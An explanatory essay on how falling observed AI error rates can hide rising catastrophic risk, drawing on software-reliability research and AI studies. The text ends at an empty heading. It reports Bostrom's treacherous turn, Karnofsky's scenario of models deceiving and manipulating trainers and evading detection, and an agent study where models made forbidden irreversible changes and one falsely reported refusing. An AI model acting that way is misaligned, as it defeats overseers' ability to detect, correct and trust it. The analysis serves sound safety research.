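# When falling observed error rates mislead about rising catastrophic risk

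## What an error rate measures and what it leaves out

An error rate is the number of mistakes people have found in a system's work, divided by the amount of work the system did. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) report error rates for new models, mostly from tests before release and sometimes from real use afterwards. Customers and regulators rely on these rates when they decide whether a model is safe enough for a job. When the rate falls from one model to the next, the danger from everyday mistakes has usually fallen too. A lower rate is not enough to show that the danger of catastrophe has fallen, because the number of catastrophes a system causes in a year also depends on how much people use it, what they allow it to do, how much damage its worst mistakes do, and how many mistakes nobody finds.

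### Terms

A *failure* is an output or action that departs from what the system should have done, whether or not anyone notices. For example, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) fails if it pays a company's invoice twice. The *observed error rate* is the number of failures people noticed, divided by the number of tasks done or tests run. *Severity* is the size of the harm that one failure causes. A duplicate payment might cost the company forty dollars, while wiring its whole balance to a fraudster might bankrupt it. A *catastrophic failure* is one whose severity exceeds a stated threshold, which should be high enough that even one such failure would be unacceptable.

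*Exposure* covers how many tasks the system does and what access and authority it has while doing them. An agent that can release money without a signature has more exposure than one that drafts payments for a clerk, even if both handle the same number of invoices. *Detection probability* is the chance that someone notices and records a failure. *Catastrophic risk* is the expected number of catastrophic failures in a period, or the chance of at least one.

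An error rate depends on what counts as a failure, and people disagree about that. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, try to apply to AI the methods engineers use to estimate how often machines break down, and the first difficulty they list is the lack of an agreed definition of failure. They would count a correct answer as a failure if the system reached it by invalid reasoning, and they would count a handoff to a human as a success if the system detected that it lacked enough evidence. A test that marks only final answers would count the first case as a success and the second as a failure.

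Which model looks worse can also depend on whether the definition of an error covers only incoherent output or only failures to refuse. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) drew 9,000 responses from each model on the same 90 prompts. GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model, produced gibberish in 6.10% of its responses. Google's Gemma produced almost none, but it failed to refuse in 14.14% of cases, a much higher share than GPT-OSS.

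### Two formulas

The observed error rate adds up all the kinds of failure a system has, each weighted by how often people catch it:

> observed error rate = sum over failure types of (rate per task × detection probability)

Catastrophic risk, taken as an expected number, has a different form:

> expected catastrophic failures = tasks done × rate of catastrophic failures per task

Unlike the formula for catastrophic failures, the formula for the observed rate includes detection and leaves out the number of tasks. The observed rate counts catastrophic failures as one type among many, but they are so rare that they contribute almost nothing to it.

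Versions of the risk formula are common in papers on AI testing. The stress-testing paper multiplies the expected number of queries by the probability of failure per query, and adds that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by orders of magnitude in how many failures they would produce at scale. Pan and colleagues define risk as the probability of a violation times its average severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies the failure rate on a benchmark by a factor for how often the situation comes up in the real world and by the severity of the harm.

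Products of this last kind give an expected amount of harm, which is useful for budgeting but can mislead about disasters. A million errors that cost a dollar each and one error that costs a million dollars have the same expected harm. Pan and colleagues themselves warn that severity in AI agents is often heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless and a few are enormous. Counting failures above a threshold keeps the enormous ones separate, but it requires specifying the threshold.

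### A worked example

Suppose that a company runs an AI system for two years and improves it in between. The figures are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done | 10 million | 1 billion | 100 times more |
| Ordinary errors per task | 5% | 0.5% | 10 times lower |
| Share of ordinary errors that people notice | 90% | 50% | 1.8 times lower |
| **Observed error rate** | 4.5% | 0.25% | 18 times lower |
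| Catastrophic failures per task | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 500 million | 5 times lower |
| **Expected catastrophic failures** | 0.1 | 2 | 20 times higher |

The observed error rate is 5% × 90% = 4.5% in the first year and 0.5% × 50% = 0.25% in the second. The expected number of catastrophic failures is 10 million / 100 million = 0.1 in the first year and 1 billion / 500 million = 2 in the second. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), about 10%, in the first year and 1 − e^(−2), about 86%, in the second.

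The system's improvement is real: it makes a tenth as many ordinary errors per task as before, and a fifth as many catastrophic ones. A customer who gives it a thousand tasks a year is safer as a result. The people with reason to worry are those who bear the total risk from all customers' tasks, such as insurers, regulators, and bystanders who would be harmed by a catastrophe no matter whose task caused it.

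The observed rate fell 18-fold, of which a factor of 10 is real improvement and a factor of 1.8 comes from people noticing a smaller share of errors. This drop in detection makes the improvement look larger than it is, and it also means that unnoticed errors grow from 50,000 to 2.5 million. But it plays no part in the rise in catastrophic risk, which growth in use is enough to cause by itself. If people had kept noticing 90% of ordinary errors, the observed rate would still have fallen tenfold, to 0.45%, and the expected number of catastrophic failures would still be 2.

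Catastrophes make up very little of the observed rate. If the catastrophic rate in year 1 had been a thousand times higher, and people had noticed every case, the observed rate would have been 4.501% instead of 4.5%, even though the expected number of catastrophic failures would have been 100.

### The general condition

Write *N* for the tasks done in a year and *c* for the catastrophic failures per task. Expected catastrophic failures rise from year 1 to year 2 when *N*₂ × *c*₂ is greater than *N*₁ × *c*₁. Dividing both sides by *N*₁ × *c*₂ gives:

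> *N*₂ / *N*₁ > *c*₁ / *c*₂

Catastrophic risk rises when use grows by a larger factor than the catastrophic rate per task shrinks. In the example, use grows by a factor of 100 and the catastrophic rate shrinks by a factor of 5, so the risk rises 20-fold. With the same fivefold improvement, the company could have gone up to 50 million tasks without raising the risk. To keep the risk level at a billion tasks, it would have needed a catastrophic rate of 1 in 10 billion. If a system's use doubles every year, its catastrophic rate must halve every year to keep the risk constant.

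The inequality includes neither ordinary errors nor detection. So a fall in the observed error rate, whether twofold or a hundredfold, cannot show whether catastrophic risk is rising unless there is reason to think the catastrophic rate changes with it.

Actual use is growing fast enough for this to matter. Google (2025) reported that customers who connect directly to its models were processing 7 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a minute in the third quarter of 2025. A year later the figure was nearly 32 billion, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Traffic therefore grew about 4.5-fold, so the rate of catastrophic failures per token would have had to fall by about 78% within the year to keep the expected number of such failures from this traffic level.

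Tokens are an imperfect measure of tasks. An agent that works for an hour uses far more tokens than a chatbot that answers one question, so the number of tasks may have grown more slowly than the traffic while the typical task got bigger. The calculation also gives only the improvement that was needed, and the models may have improved by that much or more. A rate of one in hundreds of millions is very hard to measure, so most people have only the observed error rate and a guess about how the two rates are related.

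### When a falling rate does show a falling risk

A fall in the observed error rate is good evidence that catastrophic risk has fallen when exposure, severity and detection stay the same, and when common and catastrophic failures share causes, so that they fall together. Suppose an improvement divides the rate of every type of failure by four. If the detection probabilities are unchanged, the observed rate falls to a quarter. If the number of tasks, the system's authority and the harm that each type of failure does are also unchanged, expected catastrophic failures fall to a quarter as well.

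These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for risk to fall. A large enough drop in the catastrophic rate will outweigh substantial growth in use. But when a condition fails, we can't infer from a falling error rate alone that risk has fallen.

**Exposure.** Checking this condition requires a record of how much the system did, and Pan and colleagues say such records rarely exist for AI. They illustrate why these records matter with data from California, where companies testing self-driving cars report each disengagement, a moment when the car leaves autonomous mode. The data cover 479 disengagements by four manufacturers between December 2017 and November 2019. Ranking the companies by total disengagements gives a different order from ranking them by disengagements per mile. Per-mile rates also need careful interpretation. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but the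 decline was not statistically distinguishable from zero once the analysis allowed for the extra variation in the monthly counts.

Most public figures on harm from AI are raw counts. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The paper calls these numbers severe underestimates, since companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the laws that require reports set high thresholds. The rise doesn't prove that AI systems are getting less reliable, because use grew over the same years and the counts have no denominator. Incidents per task may well have fallen. The rise fits the worked example, in which failures per task fall while the total grows, but an increase in how often people report incidents would also produce it.

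**Severity.** When people give a system larger jobs, the same mistake does more damage, so a larger share of its failures is catastrophic. If failures per task fall tenfold while the catastrophic share rises twentyfold, the rate of catastrophic failures per task doubles. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak judged that more capable models are also better aligned, meaning that they more reliably do what people intend, but that this improvement does not keep up with the higher stakes. He drew his graphs from intuition. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) similarly calls Claude Mythos Preview the best-aligned model the company had released, and puts its overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

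The observed error rate is the rate at which the system makes errors multiplied by the share of those errors that people catch. It halves if either factor halves, and readers can't tell from the observed rate alone which one changed. Likewise, a company that starts checking its system's work more closely will report a higher error rate for a while, and can look worse than a careless competitor.

**Shared causes.** This is the hardest of the four conditions to check, because the failures it concerns hardly ever appear in tests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the simple example of a chat model that refuses forbidden requests almost every time, but whose refusals will probably fail on about one prompt in every 100 million. A test with a million prompts has about a 1% chance of including one of these, so it will almost certainly find none. Ten billion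 prompts in real use would include about a hundred. The developer could halve the model's ordinary errors and see its test scores improve without knowing whether those hundred cases had become fewer.

The developer needs a reason to believe that minor and catastrophic failures have the same cause. Sometimes they do. A model that misreads instructions will misread them in both trivial and grave tasks, and better reading helps with both. But Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's behavior on common inputs carries little information about its behavior on rare inputs, no statistical method can forecast the second from the first. There is some evidence that the causes differ, at least for factual errors, since *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) found that mild ones are mostly failures to retrieve a fact and severe ones are more often fabrications. However, many researchers expect small failures of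 any dangerous kind to appear before large ones, which would make the observed rate somewhat useful as a warning even where the causes are not identical.

### Where the worry comes from

The worry is older than today's language models. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, tells a story in which AI systems come to drive trucks and trains and fly military drones. They mostly do well, but occasionally a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic or a drone fires at civilians. Investigators find that the software made errors of judgment. Some people call for tighter regulation and others for smarter systems. Smarter systems arrive, and accidents go down. The public concludes, "The smarter the AI, the safer it is." Bostrom points out that this lesson rests on data and statistics.

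In Bostrom's scenario, researchers building a machine with general intelligence test it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no harm. The smarter it gets, the more confidence its behavior inspires. Those who still object have a poor record, because earlier alarms came to nothing, and large industries oppose them. The researchers release the system, and disaster follows. Bostrom calls this the *treacherous turn*. A weak AI behaves cooperatively, and increasingly so as it gets smarter, but once it is strong enough, it begins without warning to reshape the world according to its own values. After some point, more intelligence makes the AI more dangerous.

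The two kinds of failure in the story have opposite causes. The truck crashes because the software is not smart enough, while the final disaster happens because the software is very smart and has the wrong goal. Making the software smarter prevents crashes but makes the disaster more likely, so the accident statistics accurately measure truck crashes but not the risk of the disaster.

The treacherous turn is usually understood as deception, but Bostrom warns against defining it too narrowly. In one variant, the AI does not try to survive. It malfunctions in a way that reassures the engineers who examine it, so they believe they have learned something and place more trust in the next system, which will have similar goals. In another variant, the early good behavior involves no pretense. An AI with the goal of making its sponsor happy spends a long time being helpful and making money because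 it knows no other way to achieve that goal. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Even a perfect monitor would have detected nothing wrong before that point.

If a safe AI and a treacherous one would both behave well in tests, what evidence could count in favor of safety? Danaher (2015) raises this question in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. Sceptical theists answer the argument from evil by saying that suffering that looks pointless may serve some good beyond human understanding, so it is no evidence against God. Danaher thinks Bostrom makes the same move when he denies that we can infer that an AI is safe from the fact that it seems safe. Critics of sceptical theism have long argued that such doubt spreads and undermines ordinary beliefs and practices. Danaher suspects that accepting the possibility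 of a treacherous turn may have similar effects, and leaves open whether that shows that Bostrom's position is absurd or gives people another reason to share his alarm.

Danaher's objection has force against a version of the worry that no observation could provide evidence against. It does not apply to the worked example, because the system there has no goals and hides nothing, and anyone who could measure the catastrophic rate and count the tasks could find out whether the risk had risen. Much of the case for monitoring exposure and severity therefore holds whether or not one believes machines could turn treacherous.

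*How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (Karnofsky, 2023) tells a later version of the story that focuses on training. It begins with AI systems that answer customers' questions but give false information about products, offer unsafe advice, refuse reasonable requests and sometimes insult people. The companies deliberately provoke such behavior, penalize it and reward better answers, and the problems become much rarer. Years later, far more capable systems fake research data, steal money through security holes and manipulate the people who train them. The companies use the same method, and the incidents again become less frequent, "as far as we can tell".

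*How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* describes an argument between two people at an AI company. One points to a chart on which concerning incidents fall sharply as the models get more powerful, and extrapolates that a large enough model should essentially never have one. The other answers that the models may just have become better at not getting caught. Karnofsky gives three possible explanations for such a chart. Training may have made the systems less deceptive, better at deception, or better at judging when someone would catch them, so that they behave well only when they expect scrutiny. He says the third result could even be useful if companies audited real use so widely that the systems expected scrutiny nearly everywhere.

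In the formula, a system that becomes less deceptive has a lower failure rate, while one that becomes better at deception has a lower detection probability, and the chart looks the same in either case. Karnofsky does not claim to know which explanation is true. He writes that his argument is not "anywhere near watertight" and that training by reward and penalty might work as intended.

There is now some evidence for the hopeful explanation. In *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes a test in which one AI model tries to lure another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best available. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025, and those of OpenAI and Google improved around the same time. The improvement does not seem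 to come merely from newer models learning to recognize tests. When Anthropic removed a set of training data that had taught one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, to recognize tests, the model became both less aware of tests and less misaligned. If it had been behaving well only because it knew it was being tested, its misbehavior would probably have increased. Leike is optimistic only about models whose work people can still read and understand, and he regards aligning systems beyond that level as an unsolved problem.

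## Why testing removes common software faults and leaves rare ones

Conventional software is the best-documented case of a failure rate that falls while most causes of failure remain. Programmers find many faults by running a program and watching it fail, so they tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. Fixing those faults greatly reduces the failure rate. Hardly anyone has encountered the remaining faults, and finding out how much trouble they will cause takes an enormous amount of testing.

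A *fault* is a defect in a program's code or design. It causes a failure when an input reaches it and the program does the wrong thing. One fault may cause thousands of failures, while another may cause none during the product's whole life.

### Adams's study of IBM products

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published a study of nine of the company's most widely used software products. Adams went through several years of failure reports, traced each failure to its origin, and worked out how often a user would run into each fault. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, reprint the results. The averages for the nine products are:

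| Average time for one user to meet the fault | Share of all faults | Share of the failures users see |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A third of the faults would each cause a failure for a single user only about once in 5,000 years. This share was between 31% and 35% in all nine products, even though the products were quite different. The 1.4% of faults that caused failures most often accounted for more than half of all failures.

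If IBM had repaired every fault in the four most frequent classes, it would have removed 9.1% of the faults and prevented about 85% of the failures. Customers would rightly have found the product far more reliable, even though more than 90% of the faults would have remained.

The times in the table are for one user. If 5,000 customers run the same product, a fault from the rarest class will cause a failure for one of them about once a year.

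Adams was interested in maintenance, and found that most of its benefit came from removing a small number of frequent faults early in a product's life. After hundreds of months of use, the typical customer was better off installing a fix only after having a problem than installing every fix in advance, partly because fixes can introduce new faults.

Cobb and Mills compared tests that follow every path through the code with tests that imitate what users actually do. Using Adams's figures, they calculated that imitating users was 21 times as effective at lengthening the average time between failures. They estimated that 61.6% of the budget for path-by-path testing would go to the two rarest classes of fault, which account for 2.9% of failures. Imitating users is therefore a good way to reduce failures overall, but a developer who tests this way will spend almost nothing on the rarest faults.

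Bishop and Bloomfield (2003), in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, suggest that faults in the same program have such different failure rates because of the program's branching structure. A line of code that sits behind ten decisions runs only if all ten go the right way, so how often it runs is a product of many probabilities. Products of many random factors tend toward a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve and the values themselves spread over several orders of magnitude. Bishop and Bloomfield tested this on 28 of the known faults in a program of more than 10,000 lines developed for the European Space Agency, and the failure rates came close to the prediction. The fit for how often each part of the code ran was also good overall, but it was sometimes poor in the tails of the distribution, which matter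 for predicting the rarest failures.

### Diminishing returns

A *reliability growth model* uses the times between successive failures to estimate a program's reliability and how fast it is improving. Most such models assume that programmers repair each fault as soon as it causes a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, applied one to test data from a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the program had run for 6,380 units of time, and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. By the 130th failure, it had run for 74,364 units, nearly twelve times as long, but the estimate had risen to 1,054 units, only about 3.6 times as long.

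Littlewood and Strigini consistently saw that as testing removes the frequent faults, the program fails less often, so testers wait longer to find each new fault. Fixing each new fault also improves reliability less, because it was causing fewer failures.

In the same year two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, asked how far this kind of growth could go. They took data from an experiment in which programmers removed bugs from six programs one at a time. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 98% at the first stage that the data cover and 0.08% five bugs later. A model that fits this data assumes that each repair multiplies the failure rate by the same factor, here about a quarter:

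> failure rate per input just before the *i*th repair = e^(0.2358 − 1.415 *i*)

Butler and Finelli wanted the program to have at most one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs a second, the failure rate per input would have to be below 2.78 in a million billion. If the model held that far, 23 repairs would bring the rate down to 2.28 in a million billion, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, finding the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

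The model is based on only six data points for this program, and Butler and Finelli extended it far beyond the range observed in the experiment. They did so to grant the optimistic assumption that every repair works and improvement never slows. Even under that assumption, testing would take longer than the time available.

### A limit on what the remaining faults can do

There is a more encouraging result for those who repair faults as they find them. Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction [of software]*, proved that if a program starts with *N* faults, its expected failure rate after a time *t* in use is at most:

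> *N* / (e × *t*)

where e is about 2.718. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, give a short derivation. Take a fault that causes λ failures per hour. The chance that it stays hidden for *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*), and if it does stay hidden, it will go on causing λ failures per hour. Its expected contribution to the failure rate is therefore λe^(−λ*t*).

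Very frequent faults add little to the expected failure rate after testing because testers have almost certainly removed them, and very rare faults add little because they hardly ever cause a failure. A fault adds the most when its rate λ is 1/*t*, which means it causes one failure on average in a period as long as the testing. It then adds 1/(e*t*), so *N* faults can add at most *N*/(e*t*).

For a program with 100 faults and 10,000 hours of use, the bound is about one failure every 272 hours. Ten times as much use lowers it to one every 2,718 hours. The bound holds for any mixture of frequent and rare faults, known or not. If the fault rates follow a log-normal distribution as spread out as those of large commercial systems, the bound falls by a further factor of two to three.

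So debugging reduces the danger from faults that nobody has found, and a long record of use with prompt repairs is evidence of improvement. But the bound applies to failures per hour or per task. If a company tests its system on 10 million tasks and then uses it on a billion without further repairs, the bound allows up to 37 failures for every fault the system had at the start.

The proof also makes strong assumptions. The mix of inputs must stay the same, testers must notice and repair every fault the first time it causes a failure, and a repair must leave the other faults unchanged. Bishop and Bloomfield show how to relax the second assumption. If a fault causes *d* failures before anyone corrects it, the bound is *d* times higher. For example, testers who notice only half of all failures need, on average, two failures to catch each fault, which doubles the bound.

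Language models fit the other assumptions badly. Their behavior comes from billions of learned numbers, so it is hard to define a single fault, let alone count them. Further training that corrects one kind of answer can also change many others. The formula therefore does not carry over to language models, but the selection effect should still operate, since developers can more easily train against failures they see than against those they don't.

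### How much a clean test proves

Developers often can't wait for failures to accumulate, or can't tolerate any. They run a large test, see no catastrophic failure, and want to know how rare such failures must be. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of its tasks, and failures are independent, then the chance of *n* tests in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance:

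> (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

> *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A thousand clean tests show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. The approximation is poor when there are very few tests. With five clean tests, it gives an upper bound of 60%, while the exact bound is 45%.

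The company in the worked example had a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 500 million in its second year. To show that the rate is no higher than that, it would need 1.5 billion trials without a catastrophic failure, or a year and a half of work at a billion tasks a year. It would probably fail this test, because at that rate 1.5 billion trials produce three catastrophic failures on average, and the chance of seeing none is only 5%. To have a 90% chance of passing, the system would need a true rate of about 1 in 14 billion, far lower than the rate the company is trying to show.

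The same arithmetic applies to aviation. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. They do not consider this absurd, because a fleet of a thousand aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over thirty years. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a computer system against their similar target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, but equipment costs rarely allowed more than ten.

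That last constraint is much weaker for AI, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a language model at once. At one test per second, 1.5 billion tests would take one copy 47.5 years, but a thousand copies about 17 days. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier article and agreed that cheap computing had made very large simulated tests possible. They thought the main doubt had moved to the test setup and the means of deciding whether an output is correct. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on what testing can establish. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for.

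For AI agents, checking the results is likely to be the harder part of testing. A person or program must examine all 1.5 billion results and recognize any catastrophic failure. If the checker would miss half of such failures, finding none in a test of that size supports an upper bound on the failure rate of only 1 in 250 million.

According to Littlewood and Strigini, programmers who fix a fault found in testing can't automatically count the earlier failure-free testing as evidence that the repaired program is reliable, because a bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount. The only direct way to gain confidence in the fix is to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing it fail. Adams's data give some support to this worry, since Cobb and Mills report that most of the failures in it came from earlier attempts to fix something else. A new version of an AI model is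 a much larger change than most software fixes.

### Even odds, and the role of prior belief

The rule of three gives an upper bound on a rate. Most people would rather know the chance that the system will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini answer this with Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior belief about the failure rate and revise it in light of the evidence. Suppose an observer starts out considering all failure rates equally likely, and the system then runs for a time *t*₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is:

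> *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. After a thousand hours without a failure, there is an even chance of getting through the next thousand without one. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, an observer must first observe a billion such hours.

On the same reasoning, a system that has done 10 million tasks without a catastrophe has only about a 1% chance of doing the next billion without one. That looks too pessimistic for most products, and it probably is, because hardly anyone starts from complete ignorance. Bishop and Bloomfield compare this result with the guarantees that their own method gives when there is some knowledge of how many faults the program contains:

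| What the observer assumes at the start | Chance of another clean period as long as the first | Chance of a clean period 100 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the failure rate | 50% | 1% |
| Exactly one fault, with the worst possible rate | 75% | 5% |
| A 10% chance of one fault, with the worst possible rate | 97.5% | 90.5% |

All three observers have seen the same clean record, but they started with different beliefs, and those beliefs matter more the further ahead they look. Someone with good grounds to think that a program probably has no dangerous fault can be fairly confident about a hundredfold increase in use. Such grounds sometimes exist for a short, simple program, but it is much harder to see where they would come from for a large language model.

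Littlewood and Strigini considered whether a developer's track record could justify confidence in its next product. If a method of building software has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the chance that it will succeed again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five safe products in a row, the chance that the next is safe is six in seven, or about 86%. The formula assumes that the next product is of the same kind as the earlier ones, which Littlewood and Strigini think is usually too generous.

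*Conservative Bayesian inference* is a way of reasoning for people who can state only part of a prior belief. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, imagine an expert who is willing to say just one thing, for example "I am 99% confident that this system fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 demands." They then work out the most pessimistic set of beliefs that fits the statement. In the 99% of cases where the expert is right, the failure rate is as high as the claim permits. In the remaining 1%, the system fails every time. If *y* is the claimed failure rate and *x* is the doubt, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most:

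> *x* + *y* − *xy*

With *x* = 0.01 and *y* = 0.00001, the answer is about 1 in 100, a thousand times the rate the expert claimed. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% doubt. To justify a figure of 1 in 1,000, the expert would need to be about 99.9% confident in the original claim.

Tests without failures can greatly reduce this kind of doubt, because a system that fails every time would fail the first test. Bishop and colleagues note that 4,602 demands without a failure are alone enough to show, with 99% confidence, a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If those demands follow the expert's statement, the same worst-case reasoning gives a chance of failure of about 1 in 93,000. That is close to the original claim, but the tests did not establish it on their own. They ruled out most of the ways the expert could have been badly wrong, but the figure still depends on the expert's 99% confidence,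 so if that was a guess, the 1 in 93,000 is too.

When regulators can't confirm that software is as reliable as a plant requires, making the plant depend less on the software can be easier than proving the software better, as it was for Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The plant's safety plan required its protection software to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software and could support a stronger reliability claim. The regulators accepted the 1 in 1,000 figure, and extensive testing later supported it.

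### When the inputs change

These calculations all assume that the tests resemble real use. The *operational profile* is the mix of inputs and situations that a system encounters in use, and reliability measured under one profile may be a poor predictor of reliability under another. Littlewood and Strigini call it a truism that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others. They knew of no method for converting a reliability figure from one environment to another.

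The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on June 4, 1996, is the standard example. The rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The inquiry board traced the loss to navigation software reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked well. One part of the software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that can't hold values above 32,767. The number always fit on Ariane 4's flight path, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, and the number became too large. The backup navigation unit failed first, and the main unit, which ran the same software, shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second later.

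The fault had been in the software throughout its successful service on Ariane 4, but it never caused a failure under that rocket's flight profile. Ariane 5's profile made a failure almost certain on the first flight. More clean flights of Ariane 4 would not have helped. A ground test using Ariane 5's planned flight path could have exposed the problem, but nobody ran one. The part of the software that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after liftoff.

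Bishop and Bloomfield observed a milder version of this in the European Space Agency program. When they changed the mix of test inputs, some parts of the code ran ten times as often as before or a tenth as often, but the overall spread of rates stayed about the same. A new mix of inputs can therefore make some rare faults common while the program looks much the same in aggregate.

Users of AI systems constantly change the operational profile by finding new things to ask for. A model's record at drafting emails is weak evidence about what it will do with a company's database. Even after a billion tasks without a failure, the rule of three bounds the failure rate only for tasks of the same sort.

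### Rare faults need not be severe

Nothing in this research shows that debugging leaves the most harmful faults for last. Adams's table sorts faults by how often users met them, not by how much harm they did. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years might destroy a customer's records or might misalign a column in a printout. A link between rarity and harm is plausible in some systems. Code for emergencies, for instance, runs rarely, so a fault in it can be both hard to find and dangerous. Establishing that link more generally would require data on severity.

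If severity has nothing to do with frequency, debugging reduces severe failures by the same proportion as mild ones, on average. This is a good reason to take a falling failure rate seriously, but the average is misleading when only a few faults can cause a catastrophe. For example, a large program might have Adams's spread of fault rates, with two catastrophic faults placed at random among the rest. If the developer repairs the faults in the four most frequent classes, the failure rate falls by 85%. But each catastrophic fault has a 91% chance of belonging to a rarer class, so there is about an 83% chance that both remain and the risk of catastrophe has not changed. The average reduction in risk is large only because, in the unlikely cases where a catastrophic fault was also a frequent one, repairing it prevents many disasters.

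The software research supports the claim that the danger remaining after debugging comes from faults that testing is bad at finding, and that the size of this danger is hard to measure. A claim that the remaining failures are becoming more severe needs other evidence.

### Repeated tests of AI agents

Most of this research is about programs that always do the same thing given the same input and state. AI agents usually include some randomness, so the same agent can do a task safely on one run and cause damage on the next. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured how often this happens. Nine models repeatedly did 20 tasks in a simulation of a company's customer service and IT departments, for a total of 2,128 runs. Each run started with a fresh copy of the database. Afterwards a program, with no AI model judging the results, compared the final database with the original and counted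 as damage any irreversible change that went beyond the task.

In one task, an agent must stop and wait for a review board's approval before changing a computer system. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the nine models, did damage in 5 of 32 runs and completed the other 27 correctly. An auditor who ran the task once would therefore have an 84% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need about 18 runs to bring the chance of missing the problem below 5%. With only 32 runs, the true rate of damage could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 33%.

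No model did damage on every run of a task, and the highest rate was 12 runs out of 16. Khurdi's main estimate of how much a single audit misses used four models chosen in advance. Those models did damage in 13 combinations of model and task, and a single run would have missed it 80% of the time on average. For a separate group of three models, the average was 57.5%, but it came from only five combinations, fewer than Khurdi's plan required for a firm conclusion.

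More capable models did damage on fewer tasks, though there was hardly any trend in the middle of the range. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, did damage on 7 of the 20 tasks, and each of the four most capable did damage on only one. If anything, the comparison understates the better models' advantage, since several of them had more runs in which to do damage. Khurdi warns that the models also differ in their makers and training, so the trend doesn't prove that capability was the cause.

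Khurdi's conclusion that tests before release can't certify an agent as safe goes further than the data. A failure that happens in 16% of runs is not rare by the standards of Adams or of aviation, and an auditor who repeats the task 20 times will probably find it. The results do show that one clean run of each task is very weak evidence, as expected from the rule of three. Khurdi also designed the tasks to make damage common enough to measure, so we can infer little from the results about how often agents do damage in ordinary work.

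The study also found that repeating a test doesn't help if the checks miss the places where damage occurs. Khurdi built the tasks on an existing benchmark that has its own automatic checks. On the review-board task, the three models in the separate group did damage 20 times, and the benchmark scored 18 of those runs as successes because its checks covered only the parts of the database that the task's goal mentioned. The agents had altered other parts. One model from Meta's Llama family made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs but said it had refused, so anyone who read only its messages would have counted those runs as safe. Khurdi proposes checking each irreversible action when an agent attempts it, on every run.

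## More capable systems, larger tasks and worse failures

Adams's data could not show whether rare software faults were also the harmful ones. For AI agents, though, there is reason to expect each remaining failure to do more harm as failures get rarer. When a system works well, people give it harder jobs and wider access, and they check its work less often.

### How reliability raises the stakes

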